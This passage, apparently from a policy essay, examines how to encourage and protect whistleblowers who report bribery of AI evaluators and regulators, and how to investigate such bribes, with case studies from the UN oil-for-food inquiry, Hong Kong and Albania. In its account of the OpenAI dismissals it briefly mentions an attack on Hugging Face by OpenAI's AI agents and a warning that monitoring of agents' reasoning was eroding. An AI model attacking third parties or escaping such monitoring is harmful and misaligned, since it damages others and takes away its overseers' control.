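ACFE also found that the median fraud lasted 11 months and cost $100,000 in organisations with a formal reporting channel, compared with 17 months and $150,000 in those without one. Organisations that set up a reporting channel may also be better run in other ways, so the channel may not explain the whole difference.

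### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what leads people to report and what stops them. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields, such as the whistleblower's job, motives and treatment afterwards.

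Where the sources didn't show whether a case had the feature, Beri and Baker gave a range. For the lower figure, they assumed that none of the unclear cases had it, and for the upper figure, they assumed that all of them did.

| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had financial motives | 27% |
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
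| Took part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Made a first report within a year of discovery | At least 67% |
| Made the first report to an outsider | 50% |
| Made the final report to an outsider | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

The shift from inside to outside reports suggests that many of these people went elsewhere only after their employer failed to act. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of them, social pressure at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report at least 40%. All of them reported anyway, so these worries may be stronger among people who stayed silent.

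Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful, famous cases. This probably explains the low rate of anonymity, because an anonymous source is less likely to end up on a list of notable whistleblowers. Retaliation may be overrepresented, since a dismissal makes a better news story. The sample is also small, so even if it represented all whistleblowers, a result of 87% would be compatible with a true share from about 70% to 95%.

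The finding on moral motives may be biased, because whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves as altruistic. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts and looking at colleagues who faced similar incentives but stayed silent. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to collect large rewards but still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives.

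Few of these cases resemble the bribery of an AI evaluator. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, whereas METR has six people working inside Anthropic. In a team that small, everyone would probably know who had complained.

### What a report is worth

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an office that would receive reports about the AI industry, two of which concern money. They say the office should pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the penalty, and that penalties should be high enough to cancel the expected gain from breaking the law. Their model is the SEC's programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the sanctions that result from a tip.

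In the earlier example of a developer that bribes an official for an early release, the penalty needed to remove its gain was about $486 million. A reward of 10% to 30% would be about $49 million to $146 million. An employee who cares only about money would report if

*qR* > *K*,

where *R* is the reward, *q* is the chance of receiving it, and *K* is what reporting costs her. For *K*, the case of Daniel Kokotajlo gives a rough scale. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that when he left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. With a *K* of $2 million and a reward of $49 million, reporting pays if the chance of a reward is above about 4%.

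Few tips have odds close to those. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 whistleblowers, or about one for every 530 tips. Many of those tips were presumably worthless, and the awards mostly concerned tips from earlier years. An accountant who has the invoice would have a much better chance, but she may not know that.

The larger problem is that a reward set as a percentage of the money collected is zero when no money is collected. This happens if a court sends the official to prison but nobody fines the developer, if the developer is a start-up that goes bankrupt, or if the payer is a foreign government that ignores the court. An AI agency could cover these cases by paying a fixed amount, perhaps a few million dollars, for a tip that leads to a conviction. The money would have to come from public funds or a levy on developers.

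Existing reward programmes cover only some of these bribes. The SEC pays for tips about breaches of securities law, which include foreign bribery by companies listed in the United States but usually not a private developer's bribe to an American official. A three-year pilot programme that the US Justice Department began in August 2024 comes closer, because it covers companies that bribe domestic officials. It pays up to 30% of the first $100 million in forfeited proceeds and up to 5% of the next $400 million. If a court confiscated the whole $208 million gain in the example, a whistleblower could receive at most about $35 million.

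There is some evidence that rewards bring in more reports. In the United States, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. The gap is large, though health care differs from other industries in many ways.

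Beri and Baker point out that the reward for reporting an offence must be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise, a company and an employee could commit an offence together, use the reward to pay the penalty and split the rest. A reward that grows with the penalty may also tempt an employee to delay reporting while the bribes accumulate. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI agency could do the same. Beri and Baker add that auditors may need a smaller reward, or none, because finding wrongdoing is already their job.

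### False tips and moral motives

The usual objection to rewards is that people will invent accusations to collect them. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed, because companies have less reason to stay honest if they expect to be punished anyway.

The $486 million penalty is enough only if honest developers are never punished. If false accusations lead to punishment for 5% of them, bribery adds only 25 percentage points to the risk instead of 30, and the necessary penalty rises to about $583 million. At 10%, the necessary penalty is about $729 million. Checking tips carefully therefore reduces the fine needed to deter bribery.

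In an earlier version of their paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detection without increasing frivolous suits. But those whistleblowers had to bring a case with evidence, whereas someone who fills in an online form risks very little. An agency could pay only for documents or facts it can confirm, and prosecute people who knowingly lie. It shouldn't punish honest mistakes, because a colleague who saw a test disappear can't know whether a bribe was the reason.

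Another objection is that paying people to report may weaken their moral motives for doing so. Someone who would have reported a bribe because it was wrong may hesitate if her colleagues will think she did it for $49 million. Beri and Baker cite a review that found conflicting experimental evidence, and they conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh this drawback. The pharmaceutical whistleblowers mentioned above are some evidence that moral and financial motives can coexist, but a study of people who came forward can't show how many others the money deterred. Letting whistleblowers decline the reward or give it to charity would be a simple precaution.

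### Making a report easier to send

Beri and Baker also propose that people be able to report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform, and that the office protect its own computers, since a stolen list of sources would be disastrous.

Web forms are the most common formal channel in ACFE's cases, at 46%, followed by email at 34% and telephone hotlines at 23%. The best form for reporting a bribe would give the insider a code so she could return to answer questions without revealing her name. She shouldn't use the form from a work computer.

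Technical tools for anonymity protect a source less when few people could have written the tip. If only four employees saw the consultancy invoice, an investigator who asks the developer for that invoice nearly identifies the source. He could instead request every consultancy invoice for the year, which takes longer but reveals less about the source.

Many whistleblowers never use a formal channel. Of those in ACFE's cases who went to a person instead, 32% first told their direct supervisor. An agency therefore needs to train ordinary managers to pass on reports quickly and keep the whistleblower's name confidential. A manager who starts asking questions in the office could alert the suspect before anyone has secured the records.

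Insiders should be able to get advice from people who aren't investigators. A junior evaluator may not know whether a dropped test is a crime, whether her contract forbids her to mention it, or whether she may keep a copy of the logs. If she can ask only investigators, her question amounts to an accusation. Beri and Baker suggest an advisory body that would tell people whether they have reasonable grounds for a report. They also note that potential whistleblowers are often too distressed to decide well. In the pharmaceutical study, 13 of 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems.

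The programme is believable only if it has enough staff. The SEC's team of 30 to 50 people receives roughly 500 to 830 tips per employee each year. An AI office would get far fewer, but some would require an engineer who can read test logs. Beri and Baker also recommend press releases, compulsory training, and endorsements from officials and industry leaders, because the American programmes started slowly when few people had heard of them. Telling people that an investigator read their report would probably do more than endorsements, because it makes them more likely to send another, even if nothing came of the first.

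Retaliation is the hardest problem to solve from within an office. Beri and Baker recommend a legal ban on it, ideally one the government enforces without waiting for a complaint, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence. Business Ethics reports that Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of named employees who exposed fraud alleged that they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. An employer will nearly always give a reason other than retaliation.

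### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The case, which is unrelated to bribery, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline.

According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its newest model when its security team asked three of its researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

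OpenAI says an internal investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers had disclosed and that the decision was not about raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

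The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation for their firing. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he says OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. He adds that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was actually fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from what he shared.

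Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the matter, such as the policy in force at the time and the messages that allegedly broke it. OpenAI had reason to worry about security. On 30 September it found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room, and federal prosecutors later charged one of its engineers with planting it. But Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If that is true, the firings could discourage future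 whistleblowers whichever account of them is right.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offence. They also asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", but whether they were whistleblowers is in dispute.

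A developer that hosts outside evaluators could avoid some of this uncertainty by writing down which staff may speak to them, through which channels and about what. The rules should also allow employees to report suspected crimes to the authorities by any means. For example, an accountant who suspects that her company has bribed an evaluator should know that sending a prosecutor a Signal message is not grounds for dismissal.

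### Whom the law protects

Someone who reports a bribe has one legal advantage over people who warn about dangerous AI, because bribing a public official is already illegal. Sayidali and colleagues recall that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The newer AI laws were mostly written to protect people who warn about such risks.

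California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the Act. An accountant who found a suspicious invoice would not qualify. She could instead rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects employees who report a violation of any state or federal statute to the authorities or to a superior.

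SB 53 would probably have protected some of the internal warnings from the three OpenAI researchers, if those warnings concerned a serious enough danger. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not messages to an outside researcher.

From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people can report infringements anonymously in any official EU language and receive follow-up questions. Bribery is not itself an infringement of the AI Act. Unless the bribe harms the EU's financial interests, protection for reporting it depends on national law, and many countries have widened theirs. A whistleblower who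 knows that a developer paid to hide a breach of the AI Act should therefore report the breach as well as the payment.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security vulnerabilities, certain dangers, or violations of federal law related to developing and using AI. Bribing an official to approve a model would plausibly count as such a violation, though a court might have to decide.

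The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 also includes whistleblower protections. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026) notes that the act would override state rules on AI development for three years, so the final wording would have to make clear whether California's protections survive.

| Law | Staff of a public overseer | Private auditors and evaluators | Reports of bribery |
|---|---|---|---|
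| SB 53 | No | Only if a developer employs them in risk work | Only if the report also reveals a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | State and local employees | Employees in California | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | National staff; EU officials have their own rules | Yes, including contractors | Often, depending on national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | No | Possibly, as contractors of an AI company | Probably, for bribes linked to AI development |
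| US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | Most federal civil servants, but not NSA staff | No | Yes |
| US protection for contractors' staff, section 4712 of title 41 | No | Employees of federal contractors and grantees | If related to the contract or grant |

The biggest gap in whistleblower protection is for evaluators whom a developer pays. METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic's employees, and federal contractor protection doesn't apply if no federal money is involved. California's general whistleblower law would protect METR's employees in the state from retaliation by METR, but it wouldn't stop a developer from ending METR's access. A contract could require a developer that removes an evaluator to explain why to someone independent, such as the state attorney general.

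NSA testers fall under the separate whistleblower protections for intelligence staff. They can take a complaint to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but they generally can't sue over retaliation. Much of their evidence would be classified, so the agency should tell them in advance exactly who is cleared to hear it.

### When the recipient is the suspect

If an official in the AI Office has taken a bribe, a tip through the AI Office's own channel could reach that official or a friend. A safer route is the European Anti-Fraud Office, which investigates corruption within EU institutions. EU officials may report to it without telling their superiors. The Whistleblower Directive also protects some people who go public when the competent authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer, though going public is a last resort for someone who may have misread the situation.

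A CAISI employee who suspects a colleague of taking bribes could report it to the Commerce Department's inspector general, the FBI, or the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal staff. All three are outside CAISI but not independent of the president, who dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. If the suspect is close to the White House, it may be safer to report to a congressional committee.

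SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and regularly share the reports with officers and directors, though they don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This rule is sensible, but small evaluation nonprofits often have no equivalent. If a junior employee suspects the director of softening an evaluation report, the person who handles complaints may be that same director, so the contract should name someone outside the nonprofit to receive them.

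An agency could send every tip to two bodies with different superiors, such as its own integrity office and an outside inspector, so that a corrupt recipient could not discard a report unnoticed. This would expose the source's identity to more people, so the second copy might omit the name and stay sealed unless the first body fails to respond by a deadline.

### Reports across borders

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes among six largely independent ways for states to verify each other's compliance. Interviews and intelligence work also involve people, while the other three methods involve AI chips or devices attached to them. The paper describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use because they need no new technology. But their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how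 loyal they remain.

A secret training run would need many engineers and technicians, whereas a bribed treaty inspector might have only one contact. International programmes therefore seem better suited to exposing what the bribe conceals than the bribe itself. If an engineer reports a hidden data centre that an inspector had certified as empty, investigators would have good reason to look at the inspector too.

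Beri and Baker suggest similar programmes for export controls, where a warehouse worker or freight agent might see smuggled chips that a corrupt licensing officer had let through. They recommend offering foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to people who help with certain criminal investigations. An engineer who reports her own government would probably need protection for her family as well, and that government may call her report treason. The treaty would have to forbid retaliation and offer her refuge before she sent the report.

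Inspectors from different countries could also watch each other. A colleague from a rival country has little loyalty to a corrupt inspector and a strong motive to report him. But that colleague also has a motive to accuse an honest inspector, so the treaty body should send such reports to investigators from neither country.

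## From a first sign to a finding

Suppose the accountant in the earlier example notices that the consultancy's $1.3 million invoice for "regulatory advice" is dated nine days after a government reviewer approved his company's newest model. He sends a copy to the reviewer's agency through an anonymous web form. He doesn't know who owns the consultancy, and the invoice doesn't mention the reviewer.

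### The first days

Whoever receives the tip should record exactly what the accountant wrote, keep his file unaltered, and separate what he saw, an invoice, from his guess that it paid for the approval. If an investigator writes that "a source reported a bribe", a defence lawyer can easily show that the accountant reported only an invoice and a suspicion.

If the accountant gave his name, it belongs in a separate file that only one or two people can open, because laws against retaliation help him only after his employer has worked out who he is.

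The agency should keep the inquiry from the reviewer and from her immediate superiors, who may be involved or may warn her. Alexander Yakovlev, a UN procurement officer who pleaded guilty in a corruption case in 2005, reported to Sanjay Bahel in the 1990s. In 2007 an American jury convicted Bahel of taking favours from a different contractor. A tip about Yakovlev sent up the normal chain of command at the time would have gone to Bahel.

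Within a day or two, investigators should copy anything that might disappear, such as messages, test logs, door-badge records and drafts of the reviewer's report. Copying only her files could alert the IT staff, so it may be safer to preserve the records of everyone who worked on the approval. Investigators generally need a prosecutor or a court to get access to her private phone and bank accounts. In the United States, the government can require an e-mail provider to keep existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while it seeks legal authority to read them.

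### Confirming the tip

Investigators then need evidence that doesn't come from the accountant. In this example, the company register shows that the consultancy belongs to the reviewer's brother, and the test logs show that she dropped two planned tests in the week before the approval. A newspaper story about the invoice would add little if the accountant was also the newspaper's source.

The inquiry into the UN's oil-for-food programme shows how much old records can confirm. The programme let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods. In 1996 Yakovlev was handling the contract to inspect that oil, and SGS was one of the bidders. While he was doing so, a man calling himself "Pintora" phoned Jeffrey Newell, a vice-president of SGS. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Third Interim Report* (2005), the caller claimed to represent influential people at the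 UN and asked whether SGS would "work with" them. The next day Newell received a fax of the UN's confidential assessment of the bids.

Nine years later, Newell's notes of the calls still contained a French telephone number. The committee traced it to the home of Danielle Paganelli, the secretary of a consultant named Yves Pintore. Yakovlev claimed to know nobody called Yves or Danielle, but investigators found an e-mail from Pintore in his UN account, and Paganelli remembered going on holiday with both men. SGS had also received a handwritten note addressed to "Danielle". A former FBI handwriting expert thought the evidence suggested that Yakovlev had written it, but could not be sure without the original.

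The leaked assessment was an unsigned draft, which suggested that either Yakovlev or the clerk who typed it had leaked it. The committee found nothing connecting the clerk to Pintore. Any one of these facts could be a coincidence, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of them.

### From a benefit to an exchange

The brother's invoice is suspicious, but to convict the reviewer of bribery, prosecutors must prove that she knew about the payment and agreed to let it influence her decision. The table shows how much of this they could prove with different kinds of evidence.

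| Evidence | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The consultancy belongs to her brother | Her family benefited | He runs a genuine business |
| Nobody can produce any advice he gave | The money paid for something else | Poor records, or a tax fraud by the developer |
| She dropped two tests | Her decision was unusual | The tests were faulty, or she ran out of time |
| The fee became due only on approval | The payment depended on the decision | He had a success fee that she didn't know about |
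| She told him when to send the invoice | She knew about the payment and its timing | Very little, if the message is genuine |

The oil-for-food committee found no evidence that SGS paid, and SGS says it refused. Yakovlev had still acted corruptly by seeking a bribe. The committee also found that other contractors, or people linked to them, had paid more than $950,000 into an Antigua account he controlled. Those contractors had won more than $79 million in UN business.

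Dates can help rule out innocent explanations. Benon Sevan, who ran the oil-for-food programme, asked Iraq to allocate oil to a small trading company. The company paid $579,669 into a Swiss account that his friend Fred Nadler controlled. The committee matched Nadler's cash withdrawals in Geneva with $147,184 that Sevan and his wife later deposited in New York. In September 2000, for example, Nadler withdrew $40,000 during one of Sevan's trips to Geneva, and the couple deposited $19,614 over the next few weeks. Sevan had declared $160,000 in cash from an aunt in Cyprus, but she lived modestly and the committee doubted that she was the source. Sevan denied wrongdoing.

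Courts differ on how closely a payment must be tied to a decision. In 2014 a Hong Kong jury convicted Rafael Hui, formerly the city's second-highest official, partly over HK$8.5 million he had received from a property developer shortly before he took office. Prosecutors did not identify anything he had done in return, but the Court of Final Appeal upheld the conviction because he had agreed to stay favourably disposed towards the developer. An American prosecutor would need to connect the payment to a specific matter, such as the approval of one AI model.

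The committee required only "reasonable sufficiency" of evidence for its findings, whereas a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An AI agency can take the reviewer off a case on reasonable suspicion, but should have much stronger evidence before it dismisses her.

### Watching, suspending and referring

If the reviewer learns of the inquiry, she can delete messages and agree on a story with her brother. In 1973, when Hong Kong's authorities asked Peter Godber, a police chief superintendent, to explain a fortune of more than HK$4 million, he used his police pass to get through the airport and flew to Britain. Yakovlev resigned four weeks after the committee questioned him about SGS, and a substantial sum then left his Antigua account. Even a covert inquiry may not stay secret. Prosecutors suspect Albania's former intelligence chief of passing secrets to a suspect.

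However, a reviewer under covert investigation may approve another dangerous model in the meantime. An agency that already rechecks decisions at random can add her files to the sample without making her suspicious. It should suspend her at once if she is about to make a decision that nobody can recheck in time or undo afterwards. Otherwise, it should probably wait for the bank records. Someone outside the agency should review the delay every month or so, because an inquiry with no deadline can drag on for years, as the one into Aldrich Ames did.

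The agency should contact prosecutors before it questions the reviewer. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't use statements that public employees make under threat of dismissal. If the agency orders the reviewer to explain the invoice or lose her job, it may learn the truth but damage the criminal case. The agency should send prosecutors the original documents, anything that favours the reviewer, and a timeline that marks the gaps.

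### What happens to her decisions

Suppose the reviewer made 40 decisions in two years, six of them about this developer. The agency should reassign her pending cases and freeze only those that a new reviewer can't judge in time. It should fully re-examine the six. It should also check the other 34, including refusals and delays, because a rival may have paid her too. If four of the 34 were corrupt, a random sample of ten would have a 77% chance of including at least one. With so few decisions, rechecking all 34 may be simpler.

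The agency can ask whether each decision still stands without the reviewer's contribution. The oil-for-food committee had to do this with its own findings. In an earlier report, it had relied partly on Yakovlev to criticise his superior, Allan Robertson, for letting SGS's rival, Saybolt, improperly lower its bid. Yakovlev had objected at the time, and the committee now had good reason to question his motives. It set his account aside but kept the finding, because Robertson's fax to Saybolt had questioned the price cut.

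A model may turn out to be safe even though a corrupt reviewer approved it. If the developer took part in the bribe, letting it keep the approval would reward the bribery. A reasonable compromise would be to let existing customers keep using the model but stop new sales until independent reviewers approve it. If the developer knew nothing of the bribe, perhaps because a rival had bribed the reviewer to delay a different model, a recheck by independent reviewers should be enough.

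Reversing the approval won't undo everything. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch off public access, but it can't take back dangerous information that the model has already given someone. If the developer has published the model's files, other people can keep running their copies. A waiting period of a week or two between approval and such a release would give an independent team some time to find a problem, though it would delay honest developers too.

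Exported chips are similarly hard to recover. The US government can revoke a licence and stop further shipments, but chips already in a foreign data centre will keep working unless the host country helps to remove them. Exporters could send large orders in stages. If a licence covered 35,000 chips in seven equal shipments and investigators discovered the bribe after the first, the exporter would still have 30,000 chips.

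### Powerful suspects and false accusations

Albania's special prosecution office, SPAK, has had trouble arresting a suspect more powerful than a reviewer. It accused Belinda Balluku, then deputy prime minister, of breaking the rules on equal treatment in public tenders, which she denies. SPAK asked parliament to lift her immunity so that it could arrest her. In March 2026, after Prime Minister Edi Rama had dismissed her, parliament rejected the request by 82 votes to 47, according to European Western Balkans' *Parliament of Albania blocks the arrest* (2026). Rama defended the vote, arguing that it did not affect judicial independence and that Balluku was not accused of corruption.

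Members of the ruling party argued that Balluku could no longer tamper with evidence because she had left office. Tirana Times' *Parliament Blocks Balluku Arrest and Puts Justice on Trial* (2026) quotes Professor Blendi Kajsiu, who called it absurd for them to act as both her lawyers and her judges.

Her immunity prevents her arrest but not an investigation. SPAK's head, Klodian Braho, told a parliamentary committee that a case can still suffer when prosecutors cannot restrain the suspect, according to Radio Evropa e Lirë's *SPAK*. Since the vote, prosecutors have also alleged corruption and money laundering, and linked her to two villas connected with companies that won public contracts, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Sets to Seek Parliament’s Approval Again in Balluku Case* (2026). They were expected to ask parliament again in September. Eight days later they had not, and an opposition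 leader accused them of waiting for Rama's direction, according to Albanian Daily News' *Democratic Party Leader Presses SPAK Over Balluku Immunity* (2026). Koha Jonë's *Balluku mbajti imunitetin, Komisioni Europian shfaq shqetësimin* (2026) reports that the European Commission raised the case as a concern in November.

The opposite danger is that someone uses a false accusation to remove a strict overseer. Laura Codruța Kövesi led Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors until the justice minister had her removed in 2018. The next year, a new unit for investigating judges and prosecutors named her a suspect in a case that included a bribery allegation. It barred her from leaving the country while she was a candidate to become the EU's first chief prosecutor. Romania's highest court lifted the restrictions, and she got the job. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights held that her dismissal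 violated her rights.

A developer gains from falsely accusing a reviewer only if her absence helps it. The agency should therefore choose her replacement at random and keep her refusals in force until someone has rechecked them. If a developer can release its model when the agency misses a deadline, as under the proposed American AI Security Act, the developer could accuse the reviewer in the last week to make the agency miss it. The law should therefore pause the deadline while a replacement takes over.

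The reviewer should stay on full pay and get a chance to answer the evidence before the agency publishes a finding. The Independent Inquiry Committee sent people its proposed findings and invited replies. Pintore had denied any involvement in the scheme, but he replied that he would not contest the wording.

### Who controls the investigators

Hong Kong created its Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) in 1974, after Godber's escape, and took corruption cases away from the police. ICAC's commissioner answers to the city's chief executive, and the justice department decides whether to prosecute. A committee that includes outsiders reviews the complaints ICAC doesn't want to pursue, which makes it harder to quietly drop one. ICAC even investigated Donald Tsang while he was chief executive, though a court later quashed his conviction for misconduct. But Beijing appoints the commissioner,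 so ICAC would probably be a weak check in a case Beijing wanted to stop.

A council of prosecutors and outside lawyers chooses SPAK's head. SPAK has its own investigators but relies on the national police for many arrests, and Braho told parliament that police had failed to carry out some. Tv Klan's *Vlerësime për SPAK-un, Kuvendi nën kritika* (2026) reports that the European Commission credits SPAK with independence and results in high-level cases but also describes political pressure on it.

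In the United States, federal prosecutors work under the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss. The Justice Department created its Public Integrity Section after the Watergate scandal to handle corruption cases. In February 2025 the department's leaders ordered it to drop the case against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, who denied wrongdoing. The section's acting chief, John Keller, resigned, and other prosecutors followed. According to NHPR's *How the Trump administration has undermined the fight against public corruption* (2026), the section had about 40 full-time staff in January 2025 and two lawyers in May 2026, and its open matters fell from 175–200 to about 20.

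The department has moved many cases to local US attorneys' offices. Current and former officials told NHPR that the cases often end there. David Laufman, a former Justice Department official, told NBC San Diego that the move shifts responsibility from career lawyers to political appointees. The section also used to advise the 94 local offices, but NOTUS reports that it no longer has the staff to do so.

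Large offices such as New York's can still build complex cases themselves, so the accountant's tip might well reach a competent prosecutor. But the president can dismiss the head of that office and pardon anyone it convicts. Since returning to office, he has pardoned at least 15 former officials and associates who had been charged with or convicted of corruption. The White House says he has helped victims of a politicised justice system.

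No federal prosecutor is fully outside this chain of command. Congress let the law on court-appointed independent counsels expire in 1999. State prosecutors may be able to charge the developer or the reviewer's brother, and a president can't pardon state crimes. An AI agency should probably require its inspector general to tell Congress when federal prosecutors decline a serious case, although Congress can't bring charges itself.

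### When the suspect has immunity

Inspectors under an international AI treaty would probably have legal immunity. Under a 1946 convention, UN officials are immune for what they say and do in their official capacity, and the most senior ones have full diplomatic immunity. The secretary-general must waive an official's immunity when the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN.

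The oil-for-food committee published its findings on Yakovlev and Sevan on 8 August 2005. It recommended waiving each man's immunity if prosecutors made a properly supported request. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had already lifted Yakovlev's immunity before that day's press conference, after the US attorney in Manhattan contacted him, according to UN News' *Acting on new Oil-for-Food report, Annan lifts official's immunity, pledges further steps*. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-U.N. Officials Accused of Graft* reports that prosecutors announced the same day that Yakovlev had pleaded guilty to conspiracy, wire fraud and money laundering.

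Annan promised to waive Sevan's immunity too. But The New York Sun's *First U.N. Aide Pleads Guilty, Scandal Widens* notes that Annan had let Sevan return to Cyprus earlier that summer. American prosecutors charged Sevan in 2007, and he apparently never stood trial. An agency that plans to waive an official's immunity therefore needs to act before the official leaves for a country that won't extradite him.

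The criminal and internal inquiries also had little contact. According to CBS News, Paul Volcker, who led the committee, complained that the US attorney had not cooperated with it. Two teams that don't share information may spoil each other's evidence, for example if one interviews a suspect whom the other is secretly watching. The committee recommended that the UN waive immunity and also give prosecutors access to its information, and that the UN consider whether prosecutors would cooperate in return.

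Abolishing immunity for AI inspectors would be a mistake, because a government with a hidden data centre could invent a bribery charge to arrest the inspector who found the centre. A treaty could instead let a panel of judges decide within, say, two weeks whether to waive immunity, and name in advance a country that would hold the trial. If the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose left the decision to the US–China Executive Council, and both countries had to agree, either could protect an inspector it had bribed.

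### Measuring whether the system works

A useful first measure is how quickly the agency acts on tips. For each tip, it could record how many days it took to preserve evidence, make the first independent check, and decide whether to refer the case. The agency should review the slowest cases separately, because the average can be low even when one tip about a senior official has sat unread for a year. Staff could also improve their times by closing tips carelessly, so an outsider should reopen a random sample of closed tips, much as Hong Kong's review committee examines cases that ICAC wants to drop.

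The agency should also publish the share of decisions that an independent team rechecked, with a separate figure for the most powerful models and the largest chip exports, because rechecking 90% of decisions means little if the other 10% includes every frontier model. The agency could also report how many disagreements the teams found and how many they explained.

The agency can also track the share of staged offers that overseers report, though this estimate is imprecise when there are few offers. If overseers report 16 of 20, the true reporting rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. A fall to 14 the next year would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

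The number of convictions is a much worse measure. Suppose officials take ten bribes in a year and investigators prove one. After a reform, officials take two bribes a year, and investigators again prove one. Bribery has fallen by 80% and the probability of detection has risen from 10% to 50%, but the number of convictions is the same. Convictions also come years after the bribes, so they may reflect the work of a previous director.

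The number of convictions can stay level while prosecutors change what they pursue. The US Justice Department's Fraud Section convicted 235 people in 2025, about as many as in 2024, even though its work on foreign bribery shrank, according to Mondaq's *2025 DOJ Fraud Section Year In Review*. The European Commission wants more final convictions in Albania's high-level corruption cases, which is reasonable for a country where SPAK, the special anti-corruption prosecution office, handled 871 criminal proceedings in 2025. But an AI agency with 60 overseers may have years in which nobody takes a bribe. If its budget depended on convictions, its investigators would have a reason to spend those years prosecuting trivial cases, such as clerks who accepted concert tickets.
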